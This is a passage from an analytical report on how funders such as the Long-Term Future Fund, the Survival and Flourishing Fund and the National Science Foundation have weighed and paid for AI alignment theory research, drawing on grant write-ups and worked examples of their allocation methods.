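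Opinions about the theory remain divided. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and wrote that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. If so, that is a conceptual payoff of the kind MIRI had promised. But this is an insider's judgement, made during an appeal for donations, and influence on how people discuss agency does not necessarily mean influence on how they build AI systems.

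By then MIRI had eliminated the team as part of the change in strategy, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) by Abram Demski, one of the team's researchers. Demski had spent much of the first half of 2024 engaging with the process that led to this decision. When he wrote the post in August, he had been out of a job for a little over a month and was applying for grants to continue his research on his own.

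## The Long-Term Future Fund's small grants to individual theorists

A theorist working alone, as Demski hoped to do in 2024, costs much less than an institute. The Long-Term Future Fund supports many such theorists. It pools donations, which a committee of managers spends on reducing catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI. Until 2021 its grants to theorists mostly ranged from $20,000 to $100,000.

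For several years the fund's managers publicly explained almost every grant. The manager who wrote each explanation signed it and often included their doubts. This makes the fund's reports the best public record of how a funder weighed alignment theory case by case.

### How the managers choose

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) covers a typical early round. Applicants had about a month to apply, and then two more weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The managers voted independently, discussed the applications and settled on 21 grants worth $875,150. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation for it.

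Most of the fund's managers also did other work. Oliver Habryka, who wrote many of the longest explanations, worked on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021, also worked for Open Philanthropy, and Evan Hubinger, a guest manager that year, worked at MIRI.

The managers could choose only among the people who applied. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), Habryka wrote that he had many ideas for projects he would rather have funded than the ones he received. He often recommended an application because it was one of the few of a kind he considered important, as long as it met a moderate standard of quality, so he could recommend a grant for a project he felt lukewarm about.

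In their report on grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe the fund's policy of leaning towards a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are more neutral. They reason that a single enthusiast is more likely to spot a project with a very large payoff than a committee whose members all mildly approve. Open Philanthropy's committee averaged its members' votes on MIRI, which gives an enthusiast much less influence. The fund's policy suits speculative theory better, but adding managers raises the chance that one of them will overrate a weak proposal.

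The fund also gave MIRI $50,000 in the spring of 2019, but Habryka was unsure that the money would achieve much. The best organisations may have far more effect than the rest, but he found it hard to know in advance which they were. He also thought that spreading grants more widely would teach the fund more, and that a group with too much money may hire too fast and lose its focus. He ended up "confused about the marginal value of giving MIRI more money". MIRI's two-year Open Philanthropy grant of 2019 was more than 50 times as large, so the fund's contribution could hardly determine what MIRI did, whereas $30,000 could determine whether a single researcher's work happened at all.

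### Reasons about the idea

Two of the six grants below come from the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 rounds, one from its *November 2020* round, and three from its *May 2021* round.

| Grantee | Year and amount | Manager | Opinion of the idea | Opinion of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | 2019, $30,000 | Habryka | Very unlikely to help with the core problems | A model of how to enter the field |
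| Alexander Siegenfeld | 2019, $20,000 | Alex Zhu | Promising | Technically able, thinks clearly |
| Vanessa Kosoy | 2020, $100,000 | Habryka | Promising, mainly on other people's advice | Strong references, excellent critic |
| Adam Shimi | 2021, $60,000 | Adam Gleave | Would bring hidden assumptions to light | Experienced, but new to AI safety |
| John Wentworth | 2021, $35,000 | Hubinger | Very exciting | Had earned support for whatever he chose |
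| David Reber | 2021, $3,273 | Hubinger | Mixed feelings | Would work with a trusted researcher |

Zhu, who gave the shortest reasons, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers in the spring of 2019. One of them, Anand Srinivasan, wanted to prove what an AI system can and cannot represent, given its architecture and training. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, can "have thoughts" only about patterns of stones and possible moves, so it cannot represent a plan for taking over the world. Srinivasan hoped to make this kind of intuition precise enough to prove similar claims about much more powerful systems.

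This is a version of the guarantee argument, but Zhu did not estimate how likely Srinivasan was to succeed. He wrote that the research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. He gave nearly the same two reasons for David Girardo, who was looking for the basic elements of hierarchical concepts, and for Nikhil Kunapuli, who was studying how ecosystems survive mutations. When describing Srinivasan's experience, Zhu mentioned that the two of them had co-founded a software company. He also disclosed that he and Siegenfeld had been friends since they were undergraduates. Both ties gave Zhu unusually good knowledge of the applicants and a reason to think well of them.

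Gleave made a much fuller case for Shimi, who had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing and wanted a year to move into AI alignment. Shimi planned to formally define goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition that everybody accepted, but he thought the attempt was worthwhile because researchers often misunderstand each other when they use such words loosely, and trying to define a word exposes the assumptions behind it. This is a modest form of the conceptual-payoff argument, since the grant could be useful even if Shimi failed at his stated aim.

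Gleave had reservations about Shimi himself. Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations in total, and Gleave did not know their field well enough to judge them. Gleave also set a high bar for long-term independent research because few people do it well in isolation. Shimi met that bar partly because Hubinger was mentoring him for about an hour a week, and partly because the pandemic had made it hard to find a job. Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion.

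Wentworth's project appealed to Hubinger for a different reason. The fund had first supported Wentworth in November 2019, with $30,000 for a theory of abstraction in embedded agents (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). In 2021 he applied to test his "natural abstraction hypothesis". Predicting a gas's pressure on its container doesn't require the position of every molecule, because temperature and a few other quantities carry nearly all the relevant information. The hypothesis is that much of the world can be summarised in this way, and that very different minds will therefore arrive at similar concepts. If human values also depend on such concepts, a trained model might learn those values without much special effort.

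Hubinger expected the research to clarify how models use abstractions, although he did not think it would greatly change his view of whether alignment might come about easily. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest score, one gave it a lower score, and one did not score it. Wentworth also planned to build tools for testing his hypothesis, which was an advantage over much agent foundations research because a funder could then learn something from a negative result.

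### Paying for research the manager doubts

Hubinger wrote that he would have supported Wentworth even without finding the project exciting. He thought that people who had already done a lot of good work, as Wentworth had, should have "a sort of tenure" so that they feel free to pursue ideas that others do not yet find promising. Many of the fund's theory grants are similarly based more on confidence in the person than in the agenda.

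Reber wanted to build a working demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, and colleagues had described mathematically. Hubinger suspected that the theoretical guarantees would "break in a fundamental way" in deep learning, because designers cannot fully control what kind of agent training produces, and a guarantee about one kind is little evidence about another. He still saw some value in understanding the range of possible designs, but gave more weight to Cohen's record and enthusiasm for working with Reber. He also expected the project to teach Reber skills that he could use in more promising theory.

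Reber soon stopped working with Cohen. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) reports that the fund then gave $28,320 to James Bernardi to take up the same project. Hubinger wrote that his thoughts were mostly unchanged and that he preferred to let Cohen choose his own collaborators. Hubinger had mixed feelings about the project, and the fund had now spent $31,593 on it almost entirely because he trusted Cohen, who was not the grantee.

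Habryka's grants to Turner are the clearest case of a manager paying for research he disagreed with. In 2019 Turner, a doctoral student in computer science, was looking for an impact measure, an equation that captures how much an agent changes its surroundings. A designer could use it to limit that change. For example, a system with the goal of making paperclips might turn everything it can reach into paperclips, but with such a limit it would make only a few thousand. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, discourages an agent from changing how well it could achieve other goals.

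Habryka thought Turner's line of research was very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he had spoken to agreed. He liked how Turner worked, though. Turner had read and publicly reviewed a series of mathematics textbooks, started on open problems long before he had finished studying, and asked for criticism early. Habryka hoped others would follow his example. But he worried that a grant might draw attention away from better approaches, and he wrote that he would probably not have recommended it without endorsements from other alignment researchers he trusted.

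Four years later, Habryka was still unexcited about most of Turner's research but had become much more positive about the grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes his explanation for a further $220,000, which the fund had approved but not yet paid. Habryka had expected Turner's approach to be fruitless, but Turner had found more of interest in it than Habryka thought possible. Habryka considered it more important to reward work that proves a funder partly wrong than work whose effects the funder can already foresee. His one strong regret was that the formal, academic presentation of Turner's theorems on why AI systems might seek power had led people to read too much into the results. Turner seemed to regret this too.

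By then Turner had moved beyond theory. In March 2023 the fund gave $115,411 to a team he led for work on steering vectors, adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its output. The $220,000 was for similar work on the internals of trained systems, and for "shard theory", an account of how rewards during training shape a system's values. Habryka thought more people should be trying things like steering vectors. The success Habryka saw in Turner is therefore good evidence for funding able people, but weaker evidence for the theory they start with.

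Kosoy is trying to use learning theory to build a mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment. In 2020 Habryka admitted that he had not fully understood her research agenda and had relied on references. Nearly all the researchers he heard from thought it was worth pursuing, though not all considered it the most promising approach. He had also benefited from some of her other work and admired her criticism of other people's research. He was more excited about her grant than any other in that round because he rarely found technical researchers in the field whom he wanted to fund.

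In 2023 the fund gave Kosoy another $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years, with MIRI paying the other half. Habryka still had little direct knowledge of her central work then, and he had found nobody else who could explain it to him simply. His best guess was that it would uncover confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, which he called "Deconfusion Research". He warned that he was deferring to others so heavily that he did not much trust his own prediction.

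The option-value argument is that a grant both keeps an approach going and helps the funder judge whether it deserves more money. The first grant to Kosoy kept her research going, but Habryka learned little from it about whether to fund more of it. Turner's grants preserved an approach and also changed a sceptical manager's mind, because the manager could follow what Turner was producing. Kosoy may be the better theorist, but a manager who cannot follow the mathematics could not find that out by funding another two years of it.

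Managers also disagreed about how long to trust a grantee without seeing finished work. Joe Collman received $35,000 in 2021, his third grant, to study amplification, a form of scalable oversight in which AI assistants help the human supervisor. Gleave credited him with discovering a new problem in AI safety via debate. Gleave also liked Collman's proposal to split a debater into two agents, one of which does not know everything the other knows, but could not assess it fully without a detailed write-up. After several years of funding, Gleave would normally have wanted a record of completed projects. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because ambitious research often produces nothing at first, but said he would put more weight on concrete output next time.

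Gleave's condition is harsher than Hubinger's idea of tenure, but probably better for a small fund. An academic with tenure has usually passed years of outside review, whereas several of these theorists had only a few years of online posts. Without some such condition, a manager can excuse any lack of results as a sign of ambition. But a strict demand for output pushes theorists towards small problems they can finish before the next application.

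### Who vouched for the theorists

The managers relied heavily on references, which for agent foundations came largely from MIRI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher, recommended both Girardo and Siegenfeld. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who received $30,000 in 2019 to study self-reference with methods from category theory, had impressed MIRI enough for it to offer him an internship. Zhu expected MIRI's researchers to assess the later work of several of his grantees. Hubinger supported his case for Wentworth by pointing out that he, Scott Garrabrant and Demski, all at MIRI, admired the work. He considered MIRI's researchers a good group to ask about the quality of agent foundations work.

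The recommenders were certainly among the few people able to judge the work. But they had chosen to spend their careers on the subject, so they were unlikely to question whether it was worth doing. Three recommendations from their institute were therefore weaker evidence than three from people who did not share its assumptions. If the fund had consulted people like Open Philanthropy's 2016 reviewers about Siegenfeld or Gietelink Oldenziel, it might have heard doubts like theirs.

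The evidence was broader for some theorists. Kosoy's references included researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and several who worked independently. Turner had recently collaborated with the AI safety team at DeepMind. For Wentworth, the other managers' scores are also some evidence, although those managers could read Hubinger's enthusiasm before or during the discussion.

Judging people by reputation also makes it harder for newcomers, who have none. The fund partly addressed this by paying for training that could help them build one. In 2022 it gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with established mentors, including Wentworth and Hubinger. The applicants said the programme aimed to increase the number of alignment theorists. Several alumni then received their own grants, including Matt MacDermott, who got $24,000 for agent foundations.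 Such grants help build the field even if the theory leads nowhere, although they also help existing mentors pass on their own view of which theory matters.

### More grants and fewer reasons

The detailed explanations took a lot of work. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), Habryka wrote that his explanations were less detailed than before and that he was spending less time on the fund. That November, the managers reported that detailed public write-ups might be discouraging people from applying, and they made their first anonymous grant. By July 2021, grantees could opt out of public reports, and the fund had replaced its grant rounds with rolling applications and received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety.

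The fund then grew quickly. Bergal and Zhang's report covers the 16 months from January 2022 to April 2023, when the fund paid out 327 grants and recommended $13.0 million. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The managers had explained all 21 grants in the spring 2019 round, but in these 16 months they wrote at any length about only 15, fewer than 5% of the total. Among those write-ups, only Habryka's notes on Turner and Kosoy were about individual alignment theorists.

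The rest of the theory grants appear as single lines in a table, with no indication of whether anyone at the fund believed in the ideas. Daniel Herrmann received $64,000 to spend less time teaching during a doctorate on embedded agency. Tamsin Leake received $30,000 for formal alignment and agent foundations, and Alex Altair received $8,000 to develop a framework of optimisation. Magdalena Wache received $62,040, partly to find out whether theoretical research suited her.

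Wentworth's one-year stipend of $180,000 in September 2022 also got a single line, although it was more than five times his 2021 grant. Higher pay may explain part of the increase. Managers often started from about 70% of what they thought the person could earn in industry, so that capable people could afford to do the work but the pay wouldn't attract anyone who was only after the money. At that rate, $180,000 corresponds to an industry salary of about $257,000.

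Money became scarcer at the same time. Hubinger had written in 2021 that good opportunities in AI safety could usually find funding, which makes a speculative grant seem unlikely to displace a better one. At the end of 2022 the fund raised the score an application needed, because less money was available for such projects overall. Bergal estimated that the new threshold would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the applications that still passed, and the threshold kept rising until about September.

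The fund continued to support theorists under the stricter conditions. Between May 2023 and March 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues, it paid out 141 grants and recommended $6.29 million. Wentworth received another $200,000 for a year, the largest named grant to an individual theorist in that period and about 3% of the total. His four grants since 2019 totaled $445,000. Cole Wyeth received $50,000 for a doctorate extending AIXI to agents that can reason about themselves, about two-thirds of it for tuition. The managers published no reasons for either grant. Linchuan Zhang wrote up seven grants from the period, none for alignment theory, and applicants usually wrote the one-line descriptions of the rest.

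Zhang and colleagues did not set a separate bar for theory or rank it against other research. The only field they singled out was mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. They became stricter about funding it, a change they described as mild to moderate. Other funders and employers had begun to support the field, partly because of advances by the fund's own grantees, and the managers wanted to encourage other technical approaches. This applied the neglect argument to an experimental field, and it left a little more room for theorists without committing the fund to support them.

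The acceptance rate had roughly halved, from 37.4% in the earlier period to 19.3% in the later one, when the managers rejected 666 of 825 applications. Almost all of those rejections are private, so the published grants can't show how theory applications fared. Ten theory grants from 12 applications would suggest that the managers were keen on theory, and ten from 100 would suggest the opposite, but the list of grants would look the same. The managers' stated reasons for making grants are hard to test for a similar reason. Zhu praised the clarity of thought of people he funded, but nobody outside the fund knows how many clear thinkers it rejected.

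## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's allocation method and its theory grants

Like the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives extra weight to a single enthusiast, but does so through the software that divides its money. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). The fund's home page, as copied on Longterm Wiki, lists a total of about $152 million in gifts and grants from 2019 to 2025.

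An independent researcher can apply to the fund only if a charity has agreed to receive the money. John Wentworth's 2025 grant, for example, goes through Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong.

### How the S-process works

The fund calls its method the S-process, where "S" stands for simulation. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Tallinn developed it with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, and Oliver Habryka, the Long-Term Future Fund manager. A round takes six to eight months and has these steps:

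1. An organisation applies. Its application also serves as a request for a speculation grant, an early payment that trusted people called speculators can approve. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.
2. Grant evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, draw a curve for each application. The curve shows how much good they think each further dollar would do. It normally slopes down, because an organisation spends its first dollars on what it needs most.
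3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, which show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. The software simulates the recommenders spending in turn. Each gives the next instalment to whichever organisation they think would do the most good with it, after counting what the others have already given.
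6. Tallinn looks at the result, may adjust it, and has the final say.

In an invented example, a funder trusts three recommenders equally and lets each direct $100,000 in instalments of $50,000. Each instalment can go to a theory group or a policy group. The table shows how much good each recommender thinks another dollar to each group would do, in arbitrary units.

| Recommender | Theory group | Policy group |
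|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 for the first $50,000, 6 for the next $50,000, then 0 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 8 for the first $150,000, then 6 |
| Chloe | 1 | 8 for the first $150,000, then 6 |

Ana gives both her instalments to the theory group, and Ben and Chloe give all four of theirs to the policy group. The theory group ends up with $100,000 and the policy group with $200,000.

The theory group would have lost a majority vote on funding by two to one. It would also have received nothing if the funder had averaged the curves. The average value of its first $50,000 is (10 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 4 per dollar. The policy group's average starts at 6 and is still (2 + 6 + 6) / 3, or about 4.7, after $150,000, so it would have received the whole $300,000.

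Ana could not have moved more money by exaggerating. If she had written 10,000 and 6,000 instead of 10 and 6, she would still have had only $100,000 to direct. To support the theory group, she had to give up funding something else, which makes her enthusiasm more credible than a high score that required no such trade-off.

But Ana may be wrong, and Ben and Chloe, who disagree with her, cannot stop her. Suppose they are right that her $100,000 would have done 6 units of good per dollar at the policy group. At the theory group, it does 8 units per dollar on average if she is right and 1 if she is wrong. If p is the chance that she is right, giving to the theory group does more expected good only when 8p + (1 − p) is more than 6, so p must be above about 71%. If the theory group instead did 100 units of good per dollar when she is right, a chance of just over 5% would be enough.

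The method therefore suits research with a small chance of an enormous payoff, but does badly with research that would be only somewhat better than the alternatives even if it succeeded. The software compares Ana's opinion of theory only with her opinion of other things, so she sends the same $100,000 to the theory group in both cases. The funder has to notice the difference and correct for it, by trusting her less or by changing the final amounts.

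The fund also lets recommenders publicly "disendorse" a grant. In 2025 at least two of them disendorsed the grant to the company Ovelle Bio, which still received a recommendation of $667,000. Nobody publicly disendorsed any of that year's theory grants.

### The theory grants of 2025

Twelve people made recommendations in 2025, six on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The Freedom Track is about avoiding concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track about using AI to empower the disempowered. However, any recommender could fund any eligible application. The recommendations totaled $34.33 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

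The fund also ran a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant that spends according to the equally weighted average of the twelve people's curves. This allows a partial version of the invented example's comparison, using real grants. The table covers the main recipients working on alignment theory or closely related mathematics, none of which received anything from the Fairness Track.

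| Recipient | Research | Main Track | Freedom Track | Averaged recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | Agent foundations | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 |
| Timaeus | Learning theory, with experiments | $80,000 | $195,000 | $1,000 | $276,000 |
| John Wentworth | Natural abstractions | $108,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | Agent foundations | $43,000 | $161,000 | $40,000 | $244,000 |
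| David Lorell | Natural abstractions, with Wentworth | $80,000 | $110,000 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| Topos Institute | Applied category theory | $7,000 | $211,000 | $2,000 | $220,000 |
| James Payor | Agent foundations | $105,000 | $34,000 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | $47,000 | $71,000 | $22,000 | $140,000 |
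| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | Several projects; an earlier supporter of Kosoy's agenda | $0 | $82,000 | $0 | $82,000 |

These grants total about $2.2 million, or 6.5% of the round. AI work of all kinds received 86%, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

Agent foundations grants depended less on a single enthusiastic recommender than the design of the S-process might suggest. Eisenstat, Wentworth, Lorell, Payor, CORAL and the Agent Foundations Field Network all received money from both the Main and Freedom Tracks, which had no recommenders in common, so each had at least two supporters. The averaged recommender supplied about 21% of their combined $1.67 million, compared with 10% of the whole round.

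Topos, Timaeus and ALTER relied much more on the three people in the Freedom Track. The averaged recommender gave these organizations only $3,000 in total. This does not prove that an average would have left them with almost nothing, because the averaged recommender takes turns with the others and may have passed over groups whose most pressing needs the others had already met. It gave the most money to FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, none of which works mainly on alignment theory.

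Some of the Main Track's support may have come from insiders. Two of its six recommenders were Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead MIRI, where Eisenstat and Payor had worked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes amounts by track, not by recommender, so outsiders cannot tell how much these two directed. The Long-Term Future Fund had a similar problem when it relied on references from MIRI for agent foundations.

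MIRI was due $1,607,000, all but $46,000 of it from the Freedom Track. In practice this was not a theory grant, because MIRI no longer had an agent-foundations team. The Alignment Research Center, the theory nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, is not on the 2025 list. METR, which began as part of that centre, received $548,000, but it measures what AI models can do.

Orthogonal received an earlier theory grant of $55,000 in July 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design*. The group's launch announcement, *Orthogonal*, describes it as a European nonprofit for agent foundations. One reader commented there that the group had "a pretty low chance of making a difference", but said they had donated $15,000 because its ideas were unusual enough to be worth pursuing. This reasoning is close to Krakovna's version of the neglect argument.

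### Decisions made outside the simulation

For some theorists, speculators had committed most of the money before the recommenders finished. Wentworth, Lorell and Payor had speculation grants totalling $540,000, about 77% of what the fund expected to pay them for the round. Payor's speculation grant of $210,000 was slightly more than the recommenders' figure of $202,000, and in such cases the fund pays the larger sum. Speculation grants spare theorists a long wait for money, but they let one more person fund a weak project.

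Some of the funding also depended on outside donors. Timaeus had a speculation grant of $70,000 and took the other $206,000 as a matching pledge. Under the pledge, Tallinn adds 75 cents for every dollar Timaeus raises elsewhere, so Timaeus had to raise about $275,000 to claim the full amount. Of MIRI's total, $1,392,000 also depended on matching donations. The software favours applicants who accept such pledges because it counts the outside money they will bring in. This works against the S-process's tolerance for unpopular ideas, since a theorist whom only one recommender understands may also struggle to attract other donors.

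Tallinn's trust in the recommenders mattered even more. The fund had expected Freedom Track recommenders to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million each. Main Track recommenders averaged $2.5 million and Fairness Track recommenders $600,000. The Freedom Track supplied just over half of the theory money in the table. If Tallinn had trusted the Fairness Track's recommenders as much as the Freedom Track's, and spent the same total, the theorists would probably have received much less.

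Some of these groups would also have received much more from a bigger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a simulation of how the same recommenders would have spent another $15 million. Timaeus would have received $450,000 more, and Topos and ALTER $260,000 more each. ALTER's total would have risen from $82,000 to $342,000, so its small grant partly reflects competition from other groups.

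### Tallinn's priorities

Tallinn publishes his philanthropic priorities to guide applicants and recommenders. Shapira (2026) summarised these priorities in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* while serving as a recommender. Tallinn's first priority is to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, and he divides this work into restrictive and constructive efforts.

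Restrictive efforts would slow or control AI development through certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training runs, liability laws or a global off switch. Constructive efforts aim for a good outcome if advanced AI arrives anyway. They include AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees that people can read, controls built into hardware, and "protective moralities" that might lead an uncontrollable AI to treat people well.

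Safety guarantees, which resemble the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, are the part of this list closest to alignment theory. Agent foundations does not appear in Shapira's summary. A recommender can still justify it as a step towards such guarantees, but has to explain how it would contribute to them.

The fund sometimes holds a separate round for a particular kind of work it wants. One in 2024 was for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", controls built into AI chips, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. For 2026 the fund planned rounds of $2 million to $4 million each on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Alignment theorists had no such round and had to compete in the main one. The recommenders in that round change every time, so a group can lose its funding because the fund did not invite its supporter back.

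### A recommender's reasons

The fund publishes grant amounts but not the reasons for them, so the best evidence of what persuades a recommender comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and served as one in 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026. He sat on the Freedom Track in 2024 and 2025. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists him alongside Scott Alexander, a writer, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours.

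Tallinn evidently did not choose Mowshowitz for sharing the usual outlook of AI safety donors. After his first round, Mowshowitz wrote in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* that he disagreed deeply with effective altruism, the movement behind much of this funding, and worried that it was becoming political and biased towards insiders. Panel members are less likely to all make the same mistake when the panel includes people like him, which matters because one member's support is enough for a grant.

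Mowshowitz (2024) recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that in 2021 he had trouble finding worthy applications and could give out as much money as he found good uses for. In his second round he saw more than twice as many applications, and they were consistently better. A speculative theory grant therefore displaced few good alternatives in 2021, but by 2024 it took money from something else he wanted to fund.

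In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) writes that the most valuable organisations are those that influence the AI policies of laboratories or governments in the right ways, but he continues to value "Agent Foundations style and other off-paradigm technical research approaches". His guide has a separate heading for groups working on mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations.

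The guide's general advice about giving helps explain this. Mowshowitz thinks donors should be most excited about good work that others find hard to understand. Obvious opportunities probably already have funding, and those that still need money may have a flaw that other donors noticed. But if a donor knows that others passed over a project only because they had not heard of it, Mowshowitz considers funding it "a great trade".

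This is a more careful version of the neglect argument, because it depends on why nobody else is providing funding. It works well for an unknown theorist whose research the donor understands, but it is weaker for agent foundations as a whole, because Open Philanthropy's reviewers knew the research and were mostly unimpressed. A donor who relies on the argument there needs some reason to think the reviewers were wrong.

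Mowshowitz also favours unconditional grants to people who have already done good work, an approach that resembles Hubinger's idea of tenure. He thinks having to keep justifying themselves distracts researchers and pushes them towards work that others can easily judge, and he believes this is already doing great damage to academic science. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method fits this advice only partly, since past support doesn't guarantee more and grantees must apply again each round.

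Mowshowitz cared much less about field-building than Daniel Dewey did at Open Philanthropy. In 2025 Mowshowitz deliberately gave talent development a low priority, partly because he expected other recommenders to cover it. Dewey's objection that agent foundations drew few people into the field matters little to a recommender who judges the research alone.

Mowshowitz says he had little time to test these judgements. He spent well over the required hours in 2024 and 2025, but could not seriously investigate every promising application and relied heavily on heuristics. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the problem got worse in 2026. The recommenders had more than 200 applications, and the fund expected each recommender to spend 30 hours on the round, which is less than nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz sometimes spent several times that and still felt short of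 time. Dewey, by comparison, had spent about 100 hours trying to understand just MIRI's research agenda.

Nobody can check a new mathematical theory in nine minutes or even thirty, so a recommender who backs one is mostly relying on what they knew before the round began. The choice of recommenders therefore matters more for theory than for work an intelligent outsider can assess quickly.

Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons, modifies the S-process to address this. Evaluators may ignore applications outside their own field, and funders can choose whose evaluations to follow. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round, with recommendations due around 23 October 2026. A funder could follow a specialist who has time to read the proofs, although most specialists in agent foundations already believe in the field.

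## United States government calls that ask for provable safety

Federal agencies in the United States usually publish their requirements first and then judge each proposal against them, whereas a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund can back a theorist based on what the recommender already knows. Two federal agencies have asked for mathematical evidence about AI systems. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at American universities, opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, followed in 2024 with Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ). Both agencies accepted the part of the argument for guarantees that says ordinary testing gives too little assurance. But they wanted theory about existing systems, and almost no agent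 foundations research could qualify under their rules.

### What the National Science Foundation asked for

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two fiscal years, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is any system with machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car. Applicants could request up to $800,000 for a three-year "Foundation" project or up to $1.5 million for a four-year "Synergy" project.

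NSF argued that a fixed set of tests gives limited assurance, because a system may meet conditions that the tests did not include. It thought that a guarantee covering every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible", so it expected many guarantees to cover only realistic, suitably pessimistic operating conditions. Anyone claiming that a system met a safety specification had to provide "rigorous evidence, through analysis corroborated empirically and/or with mathematical proof". This wording allowed evidence without a proof, so theorists had to compete with researchers who offered none.

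Every proposal had to do the following:

- Describe the system's learned components and explain why they suited it.
- State in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, in either mathematical or empirical terms, and why it mattered.
- Identify the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe.
- Provide an automated or partly automated way to establish how far the system had the safety properties.
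- Validate the method through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems, which could be small-scale ones.

NSF would return a Synergy proposal without review if it did not include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

A hypothetical warehouse robot shows how proof and experiment fit together under these rules. The robot must never be moving when it is within one metre of a person. It brakes as soon as its machine-learning camera system estimates that a person is within 2.7 metres. Suppose the camera overstates distances by at most 0.2 metres. Suppose also that, in the half-second the robot needs to stop, the person walks at most 1 metre towards it and the robot travels at most 0.5 metres. The remaining gap is at least 2.7 − 0.2 − 1 − 0.5 = 1 metre, so the robot is safe under these assumptions.

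The proof takes one line of arithmetic, and nearly all the difficulty is in justifying the assumption about the camera. Nobody can derive the 0.2-metre figure from first principles, because the camera system learned to judge distance from examples. A statistical method called conformal prediction can help. If the researchers measure 99 errors in comparable scenes, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of them. This holds for any distribution of errors, but only if the new scene comes from the same source as the old ones, so the bound may fail if the warehouse lighting changes.

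### The projects and their results

NSF announced 11 projects in the first round, worth $10.9 million in total, or about $990,000 each on average. A team at the University of Pennsylvania proposed to combine conformal methods with reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Researchers at Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State planned to work on distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system estimates the full range of an action's possible outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually estimates only the average, so it can rate an action with a steady return and one with a small risk of disaster as equally good. A group at UCLA and the University of Illinois proposed algorithms to verify and enforce safety constraints on AI systems that generate sequences.

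Harvard's "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term" came closest to alignment theory. Its researchers wanted rigorous methods for deploying systems like ChatGPT, with theoretical assurances that they would behave as intended. Only the Harvard and UCLA projects were mainly about generative AI. Most of the others dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines, for which engineers can often write a specification as simple as the robot's one-metre rule.

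NSF's announcement describes what the researchers intended to do, so it shows what NSF would fund but not what theory achieved. NSF requires a final report within 120 days of a grant's end. The first proposal deadline was in May 2023 and decisions took about six months, so most final reports on even the shorter projects were probably not due until 2027.

### What Open Philanthropy gained

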